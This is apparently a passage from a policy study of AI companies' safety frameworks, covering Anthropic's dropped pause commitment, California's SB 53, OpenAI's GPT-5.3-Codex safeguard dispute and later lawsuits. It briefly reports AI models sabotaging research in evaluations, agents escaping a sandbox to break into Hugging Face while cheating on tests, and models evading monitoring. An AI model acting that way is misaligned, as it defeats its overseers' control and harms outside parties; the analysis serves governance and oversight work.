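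Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, similarly found that American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 were significantly less likely to follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves if they had a history of poor compliance. They conclude that such commitments can build on an organization's existing motivation to comply but cannot replace enforcement.

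An AI company's safety framework, then, is more likely to change daily work if the company was already testing its models and protecting their weights before publishing it. Facilities under the Clean Air Act also had a regulator that could punish them for pollution regardless of what they had promised, so the good results at some of them did not come from promises alone.

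## How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause, the best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP had changed how the company worked. Its promises should also have had a better chance of lasting than most, because Anthropic was already testing its models for dangerous abilities when it published the RSP, its first safety policy.

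### What the promise said

The first RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their level.

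Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods) at which it would become dangerous. Anthropic would repeat the tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model that fell just short of the warning level in one round would still be below the danger level in the next.

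The company expected these rules to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. It said it would substantially loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

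Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version, in October 2024, widened this exception to cover any rival. The table shows how the promise changed across versions.

| Version | What would make Anthropic stop | When others' behavior would excuse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | It cannot meet the safety requirements for a model's level | An extreme emergency, after consulting governments and, where possible, explaining itself publicly |
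| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | It lacks the required safeguards and has no equally good temporary ones | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk to the world |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | One of two situations that depend on its rivals | It needs no excuse outside those two situations |

Under the second version, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to act. But the exception was in a footnote, and the opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. In an earlier statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic had said it was adopting its rules "unilaterally".

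Some employees made the promise sound even firmer. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since replied that he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change. Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, concedes that the company and its staff made the commitments sound more ironclad than they turned out to be, and calls this poor judgment.

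### The promise at work in May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer adequately show that its models would be of little help to someone with basic scientific training trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. The policy required the company to treat that doubt as if a model had crossed the threshold, so it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Because the safeguards were ready, it did not have to pause.

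The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic credits the RSP with pushing it to develop them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, says engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff, he says, dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure partners selling the models used the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities, and Karnofsky believes they would not have achieved the same protection without something like the RSP. His account comes from inside the company, but it is the best evidence that the policy changed Anthropic's conduct.

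Anthropic had loosened the policy twice in the preceding weeks. In the first RSP, it had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise on 31 March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not develop in neat levels. Instead, it would review its whole list of thresholds whenever it strengthened its safeguards.

On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to achieve. The standard already didn't require protection against the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Now it didn't require protection against any "sophisticated" insider, which Anthropic defined as anyone who had lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or could request temporary access. The company reasoned that attackers were more likely to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards than to steal it, and that few employees could steal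 it anyway. Anthropic called this "a minor revision". It may have been right about the risk, but it removed a demanding requirement less than three weeks before the standard took effect. According to Karnofsky, some people at the company had thought ASL-3 was supposed to stop even employees with authorized access to the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available.

### What version 3.0 says

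Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, the same week the Pentagon gave the company an ultimatum over its usage limits. It presents dropping the commitment to pause as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if Anthropic paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research. The company wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

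The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, the policy recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even top-tier states could not steal the model or misuse it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyze records of all critical development work, and test its models' behavior systematically. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

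Two new kinds of document replace some of the old requirements. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for improving safety, against which Anthropic will grade itself, but these are "not hard commitments". Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it considers the benefits of its models worth the danger. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on the policy.

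Appendix A contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could dramatically speed up research in sensitive fields such as AI.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
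| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

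These commitments do not require a delay in what seems the most likely situation, where a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. In the second situation, a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from its promise. Anthropic also has to judge its rivals' unreleased models and private safeguards, and admits it will often lack the information to do so. Karnofsky himself expects Appendix A to do little good or harm as written, and sees it mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions.

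Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, without restoring the commitment to pause. Version 3.1, in April, stated explicitly that the company could pause even when the policy didn't require it. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, in July, redefined the threshold for AI research and required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in its public Risk Reports. It also required Anthropic to give the fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

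### Karnofsky's defense

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had been pushing for the change since February 2025. Speaking for himself rather than for Anthropic, he argues that safety policies were supposed to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He says they were never supposed to bring about a voluntary pause. He accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of a firmer promise and is responsible for it.

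In Karnofsky's view, a policy works mainly as a forcing function, a public goal that makes staff and executives uncomfortable when they fall behind. The classifiers succeeded because the goal was ambitious but achievable. But the requirements for later levels appeared to include protecting model weights from hackers working for a government, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing the company almost as much. Staff therefore had no useful target. They could either gamble on long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

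Karnofsky also argues that rigid promises distort a company's judgment of risk. Announcing that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, so people had a strong reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he says he felt the pressure to reach that conclusion.

The original plan also assumed that tests would show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous. In practice, a company can often show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, and after a large laboratory trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that its models posed a high risk of helping people make biological weapons. Karnofsky thinks that a company pausing under such uncertainty would look alarmist and mainly help its competitors raise money and hire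 staff. He does not rule out a future pause, but he doubts that anyone can specify the right conditions for one in advance.

Some people worried that regulators would see the change as proof that companies' safety standards are just talk. Karnofsky replies that this message is largely true, since companies will not take such costly measures alone, and that regulators may conclude they cannot leave safety to the companies. He preferred to revise the policy early and explain why, rather than invoke the exception at the last moment. Waiting could have taught other developers that they can discard a commitment as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

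### What critics say Anthropic owes

Many critics accept that the old policy was unworkable. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still answer for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz takes a similar view, and credits the company with announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. But he argues that people had relied on the promise when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it.

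Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risks, alleges that Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas agrees that the RSP played some role in recruitment but disputes the point about regulation. He thinks the aim was to show that such rules worked, which would make them easier to turn into law.

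The critics also say that people should now trust Anthropic's promises less. Mowshowitz recalls that employees once reassured outsiders that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did. When Thomas described Anthropic as "committed" to the new reporting rules, Habryka objected that "intending" would be more accurate. In Mowshowitz's view, public anger was supposed to enforce the policy, and he faults Karnofsky for treating it as a reason to make fewer commitments.

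METR's Chris Painter worried that without a clear threshold, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. He welcomed the risk reports and published safety goals, however.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI but giving their own views, first disliked version 3.0 but viewed it more favorably as they studied it. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, since doing so no longer breaks a prominent promise. However, they had always doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one it would not follow. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and note that the company did not weaken any existing safeguards.

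Their most useful observation is that the policy's starting point has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals lacked similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them only if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. If nobody knows what rivals are doing, the weaker safeguards therefore stay in place, whereas under the old policy the strong ones would have.

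Williams and Freund also argue that Anthropic could have promised more without risking its competitive position. It could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before deploying models above a certain level. They also say that if the real problem is collective action, the company should have pushed harder for regulation. Nine months later, Amodei's legislative proposals of November 2026 partly addressed that last criticism.

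### Time inconsistency or a bad promise

The change looks a lot like time inconsistency. In 2023 the promise brought Anthropic goodwill and recruits and required little sacrifice in the short term. By 2026 Anthropic had most of those benefits, its models were far more valuable, and its rivals were close. Semafor reported that an executive explained the change by saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic kept the part of the promise that it found manageable, having introduced ASL-3 at what it called "reasonable costs", and gave up the part that might have stopped it from training new models.

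Time inconsistency alone can lead a company to abandon a promise without learning anything new, but Anthropic did learn something. It found that its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments were acting more slowly than it had hoped. These are good reasons to change a policy. But Karnofsky says that the political situation had long been known by 2026 and that unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea. If he is right, the promise was a mistake from the start, and changed circumstances are a weaker excuse for dropping it.

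The commitment was also badly designed by the standards of the theory. Anthropic promised more than it was likely to deliver, when a smaller promise would have been easier to keep. The commitment was in the summary but its main exception was in a footnote, so Anthropic lost trust much as the Reserve Bank of Australia had when people remembered only "2024". Anthropic also had to decide whether its own model had crossed the line, even though the answer could force it to stop. As in the earlier example of a lab reporting to a regulator, the more a lab stands to lose from an honest answer, the less anyone can learn from its answer.

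Karnofsky's solution was to reduce what Anthropic would lose by being honest. The company could instead have kept the commitment to pause and let an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. He thought few organizations had both the expertise and the independence to do this, and version 3.0 calls outside review an experiment. The objection was fair in February, though by October METR was working inside the company.

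Anthropic followed its procedure for changing the policy. The board approved the new version, and the company published it with its reasons. But the first RSP had led readers to expect mostly small updates and mentioned a substantial loosening only as an emergency response. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, and Anthropic did not claim an emergency.

Anthropic also removed one threshold at an uncomfortable time. Under version 2.2, if a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its latest model had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold in version 3.0. In the company's favor, it had been working on the rewrite for a year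 and had already begun publishing reports on the same risk without waiting for a model to cross the threshold.

On this evidence, Anthropic made a promise it was unlikely to keep, then used a legitimate procedure to withdraw it before it required a pause. Whether the public lost much depends on whether a pause by one company would have reduced the danger. Karnofsky thinks it would mostly have helped less careful rivals, while Williams and Freund think it could have been a credible warning that moved others to act. No leading company has tried a long pause, so neither side has much evidence.

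The replacement relies on embarrassment, but companies that abandoned their climate targets rarely suffered from it. Anthropic has made it harder to drop a goal quietly by promising to keep old roadmaps online and to report any goals it misses. By April 2026 it had met two modest goals by launching a set of security research projects and finishing an internal report on how long it should keep data.

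### The threshold Anthropic crossed in November 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to cross the threshold for AI research. One is for models to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate, if automated research is plausibly a major cause and further acceleration is likely.

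Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and training methods each normally improve threefold in a year, together they produce a ninefold improvement (3 × 3). Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. In July, Anthropic also made the threshold harder to cross by specifying that it would not apply if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's help.

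Anthropic nevertheless said on 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones.

The policy did not require a pause in response. It called for the security research, record-keeping and behavioral testing in Anthropic's plan. It also required at least one outside reviewer to examine any Risk Report that covered a highly capable model and omitted important information. The text is unclear about when that duty begins if the company has crossed the threshold only on the basis of a forecast, because the duty applies to a particular model, not to the company's rate of progress. Appendix A probably did not require a delay either. OpenAI and Google had models of similar ability, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence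 of a lasting lead, and OpenAI's recent security incidents made it hard to argue that every competitor had the risks under control.

The closest equivalent threshold in version 2.2 was a roughly thousandfold increase in effective compute in one year. Crossing it would have triggered a much more demanding requirement, security that could stop state-backed thieves, which Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not build without slowing down drastically. The old promise was meant for this situation, but the November announcement does not prove that the old policy would have forced a pause, because the two thresholds measure progress differently.

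Anthropic did slow down a little, with the six-week training delay and the 14-day wait. Amodei also said in his November essay that the company was holding back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. These were new decisions that the RSP did not require. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but a six-week delay to one training run is a weak test of his view.

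Anthropic's announcement gives some support to Karnofsky's claim that a company will be more honest about a threshold if crossing it does not force a pause. The company's August risk report is evidence against that claim. Crossing the threshold would not have forced a pause then either, yet METR concluded in November that the report had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The announcement came five days after METR published its own estimate that progress had roughly doubled, and it appeared in a document where a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Either pressure may have mattered more than the new policy.

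## When the law makes a company follow its own policy

Anthropic could withdraw its commitment to pause because the RSP was voluntary. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek penalties if they don't. Each developer still writes its own framework, so the law only requires it to do what it chose to promise.

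### How SB 53 works

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a framework.

California's SB 53 requires the companies it covers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from using its models internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify the safeguards. An analysis for state legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy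 and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described the approach as "very light-touch" and much narrower than the bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

A company must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. If a change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It doesn't have to give advance notice, and the justification doesn't need anyone's approval. A company could loosen a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new version and justification on 31 March. The statute does not settle whether the old published text or the new unpublished one would govern that release.

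SB 53 also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A company has a defense if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

That defense applies only to statements. A company that fails to follow its own framework because it honestly misread it has still violated the law. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. Only California's Attorney General can sue for it, so customers and watchdog groups cannot take the company to court under these provisions. The act does not apply to the extent that federal law overrides it or that it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

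### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares SB 53 with newer laws in New York and Illinois, which both take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act instead places duties directly on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet those duties. Signatories commit to write and follow a safety framework.

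| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow the framework | Yes | Yes | Similar to California's | Yes, for companies that sign the Code |
| Freedom to amend | At any time; publish material changes and reasons within 30 days | At any time; publish material changes | Company can revise its own framework | At any time; explain changes to the EU's AI Office |
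| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Civil penalties | Up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). In California, only the company itself judges whether it has complied, unless the Attorney General investigates. An audit helps less if the company's framework requires little. In the chemical industry, for example, outside certification had no measurable effect on emissions.

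Europe's fines are much larger. A fine of 3 percent of yearly revenue would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. However, the European Commission can impose that fine only for breaching the AI Act. Departing from a framework may be evidence of a breach, but is not necessarily one.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported the same day that Sam Altman had described the model as OpenAI's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework.

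OpenAI was more cautious in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but the model was the first to pass all three of the company's warning tests. In one test, which simulated attacks on computer networks, the model succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. Because OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, it treated the model as High and applied safeguards against misuse, such as monitoring users' requests and checking some users' identities.

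The dispute was about a different danger, that the model itself might work against OpenAI. For each threshold, OpenAI's framework lists the risks in one column and the safeguards in the next. The safeguards for High cyber ability include protections "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning OpenAI's own heavy use of the model, and that entry sets no further condition.

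The neighboring entry on risks does mention long-range autonomy, which the framework defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a cyberattack for example, without human direction. The entry's warning begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" and describes models that could get around OpenAI's own controls, such as monitoring or sandboxing (confining a program so that it cannot reach other systems). Such a model could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.

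The Midas Project argued that a High rating was enough to require the misalignment safeguards, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply. OpenAI said the safeguards were needed only if a model had both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, and that this model lacked the autonomy. It had already written in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

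OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. Under the framework, staff are supposed to choose safeguards by working out how a harm could occur, and the column in question is headed "guidelines". A separate table calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model combines long-range autonomy with any High ability, which suggests that OpenAI considered autonomy and High abilities together.

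The Midas Project's reading is more natural, though, because the condition is missing from the entry that states the requirement. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show it is protected against a misaligned model. This implies that OpenAI should demonstrate a lack of autonomy as part of its safeguards, instead of treating it as a reason to skip them.

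Outside readers mostly sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and another commentator, Steven Adler, agreed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written ten months before the dispute, when nobody had a stake in the answer, also listed misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cyber ability, but added "probably".

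### Whether the model lacked long-range autonomy

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed reason to believe that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". This improvement doesn't prove that the model had long-range autonomy, but OpenAI had not defined how much autonomy would qualify.

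Apollo Research tested the model before release and found it better at sabotaging AI research than any model Apollo had previously evaluated. Apollo warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model cannot do, as OpenAI's did. However, these tests were short, and Apollo explicitly told the model to commit sabotage. In Apollo's other tests, the model rarely deceived people covertly.

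OpenAI could not tell whether the model had High cyber ability and assumed that it did, but when it could not measure long-range autonomy well, it concluded that the model lacked it. The cyber assumption called for misuse safeguards that OpenAI had spent months preparing, while a finding of long-range autonomy would have called for safeguards it didn't have. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment.

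The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026 there was no public finding on the allegation. California had, however, sued OpenAI in November over what the state called deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

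The disputed clause came up again in July, after OpenAI models escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same misalignment safeguards. OpenAI had warned in its framework about models that could get past sandboxing, but the attack involved other models, so it cannot show whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards in February.

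If the Attorney General brought a case over the model, the good-faith defense might protect OpenAI's statement that it was "confident in our compliance", but it would not excuse any missing safeguards that the framework required. The court would have to decide what the framework meant, and SB 53 has no rule for interpreting unclear wording. In contract cases, courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. If they did the same with safety frameworks, companies would benefit much less from ambiguity.

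### Why the law can reward vague promises

Suppose two large developers each release a model that gives dishonest answers to 60 percent of the questions on a test. The first developer's framework forbids releasing a model that is dishonest more than half the time. In its own framework, the second developer promises to "consider appropriate measures" if a model is dishonest. Only the first developer has clearly violated SB 53, even though the models are equally dishonest and the first developer gave the public more useful information.

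A company's lawyers can foresee this and will advise it to write a less precise policy, as the second company did. In August 2025, xAI set a precise threshold for honesty, then sidestepped it within a week. SB 53 now makes that kind of precision risky.

A company that has already made a precise promise can amend it before it becomes inconvenient. If the company expects to reach a threshold next month, it can move the threshold this month, although the amendment does not undo any earlier violation. The law requires a public reason for the change, which may embarrass the company but does not necessarily stop it. Anthropic, for example, dropped its commitment to pause and gave detailed reasons for doing so.

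The fines are also small compared with the money at stake. Gallagher notes that Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in yearly revenue in early 2026. At that rate, a company takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. A long-running violation might lead to several penalties, and Nolan reported that the total could reach millions of dollars. Even a fine of that size would rarely change a decision about a major model.

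Some people think the law should leave the content of safety policies to companies. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that the technology is changing too quickly for officials to decide which safety practices are best. Gallagher accepts that officials shouldn't write the technical rules but sees no reason for each company to write its own. She points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit sets the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Under such standards, a company could not reduce its duties by choosing weaker words for its own policy, though it could still lobby the people who write the standards.

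### Keeping the enforceable text separate

A company can also make its firmest promises in one document and use another to comply with the law. Anthropic does this with its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. According to Gallagher, it is much thinner than the RSP was at the time. It sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

When Anthropic rewrote the RSP two months later, it therefore did not need to change the text that California can enforce. In a footnote to version 3.0, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and will handle statutory definitions such as California's in separate compliance documents. The practices Anthropic had praised SB 53 for protecting were mostly about transparency, and the law did not protect the commitment to pause.

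A company can have legitimate reasons for keeping two documents. Each law has its own definitions, and a company that answers to several regulators may want one text for all of them. A company may also set more ambitious goals in a document that cannot lead to a fine. If the RSP had been enforceable, Anthropic might have weakened it sooner. But with two documents, the most ambitious promises have the least legal protection, and readers can easily assume that the law covers both.

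OpenAI (2026) adopted a similar arrangement when it published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, almost four months after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework describes a tier of cyber ability in nearly the same words as the Preparedness Framework's High threshold, but doesn't attach the misalignment safeguards that caused the dispute. OpenAI instead commits to "appropriate" mitigations and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless further measures sufficiently reduce that risk. The framework also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". A complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex would be much harder to make under this text.

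OpenAI's compliance document is weaker than its Preparedness Framework in some respects but broader in others. It covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the framework's main categories, and it treats loss of control as a separate risk.

The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says outside its compliance documents about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic claimed in a voluntary Risk Report to be using a safeguard that it had switched off, the Attorney General could act. The ban would not stop Anthropic from openly withdrawing a promise, because the withdrawal is not a false statement.

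### What a low legal floor can still achieve

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thinks SB 53 requires so little that violating it would be especially embarrassing. A company only has to choose a plan, be honest about it, and follow it until the company changes it. Even so, the law gives investigators evidence they would not otherwise have.

A company that redacts a required document must describe the redaction and explain the reasons for it, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries, but they record what the company believed at the time.

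The law also forbids a company to punish employees for reporting a violation to the Attorney General if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. If an employee proves that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

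These provisions may matter more than the fines. In the earlier table, the patient lab had a 50 percent chance of being caught and broke its promise because the gain of 100 exceeded its expected loss of 67.5. If records and protections for employees raise that chance to 80 percent, the expected loss rises to 108 and the lab keeps its promise, even without a fine. If each unit is $1 million, a single fine would add at most 1 to the loss.

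A compliance document can also contain promises specific enough to check. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a second allegation from the Midas Project in September. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models. Outsiders can easily check whether an assessment was published, which was not true of the safeguards in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The allegation also closely fits the statute, which requires a large developer to summarize the assessments it made under its framework when it releases a new model.

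The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in the evidence that SB 53 provides. Developers must report incidents that involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. The attack fell outside these categories, so OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

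State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. By September he was calling the omission a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI, which had not supported the bill until the governor signed it, asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The gap is in incident reporting. OpenAI still had to follow its own framework during the tests, as far as the framework covered them.

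### What companies tell investors

Investors can sue over some safety statements without waiting for the Attorney General. The main federal rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers false or misleading statements that would matter to a reasonable investor. Investors must show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was, and that they relied on it and lost money as a result. The rule also applies to shares in private companies.

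A stricter rule applies when a company first sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, the company can be liable for a materially false statement in its registration documents even if the mistake was honest. Anthropic used documents of this kind to disclose that it had met its threshold for AI research, so once the sale went ahead, buyers could sue if its account of that decision was materially false.

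Breaking a published policy is not automatically securities fraud. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code. The court held that the code stated the company's aspirations and did not guarantee compliance. An AI company that says it "aims" to pause has a similar defense, but not if it says it tested a model before release when it did not, because that is a false statement of fact.

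Investors also sue over their own losses, which may have little to do with public safety. If a company skips a safeguard and its share price rises, shareholders have no loss to recover, even if the danger to everyone else is great. A company can also reduce its legal risk by warning investors that it may change its safety policy, so it has a reason to be more candid with investors than with the public about how little it has promised.

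## OpenAI's safety statements in the lawsuits of 2026

A state attorney general can sue over a misleading safety claim even if no investor or customer lost money. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and California in November, and both relied on OpenAI's public statements about safety. The states' claims about the company's conduct are allegations, although OpenAI has confirmed some of the underlying facts.

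### How an assurance becomes evidence

Suppose a company publishes a statement that its staff watch every test of its most dangerous models, but nobody watched the test that went wrong. Because of the statement, the state can compare what the company said with what it did, rather than having to argue about how much monitoring a careful company does.

Warnings can also count against the company that issued them. A company that has written for years that AI models may attack other people's computers can hardly argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. Its safety policy also shows which precautions it considered necessary, although courts generally treat a company's own policy as evidence of what reasonable care requires, not as the legal standard. A company could reduce this legal risk by publishing less, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework.

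### California's complaint

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no person directed the attack, and the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the tests.

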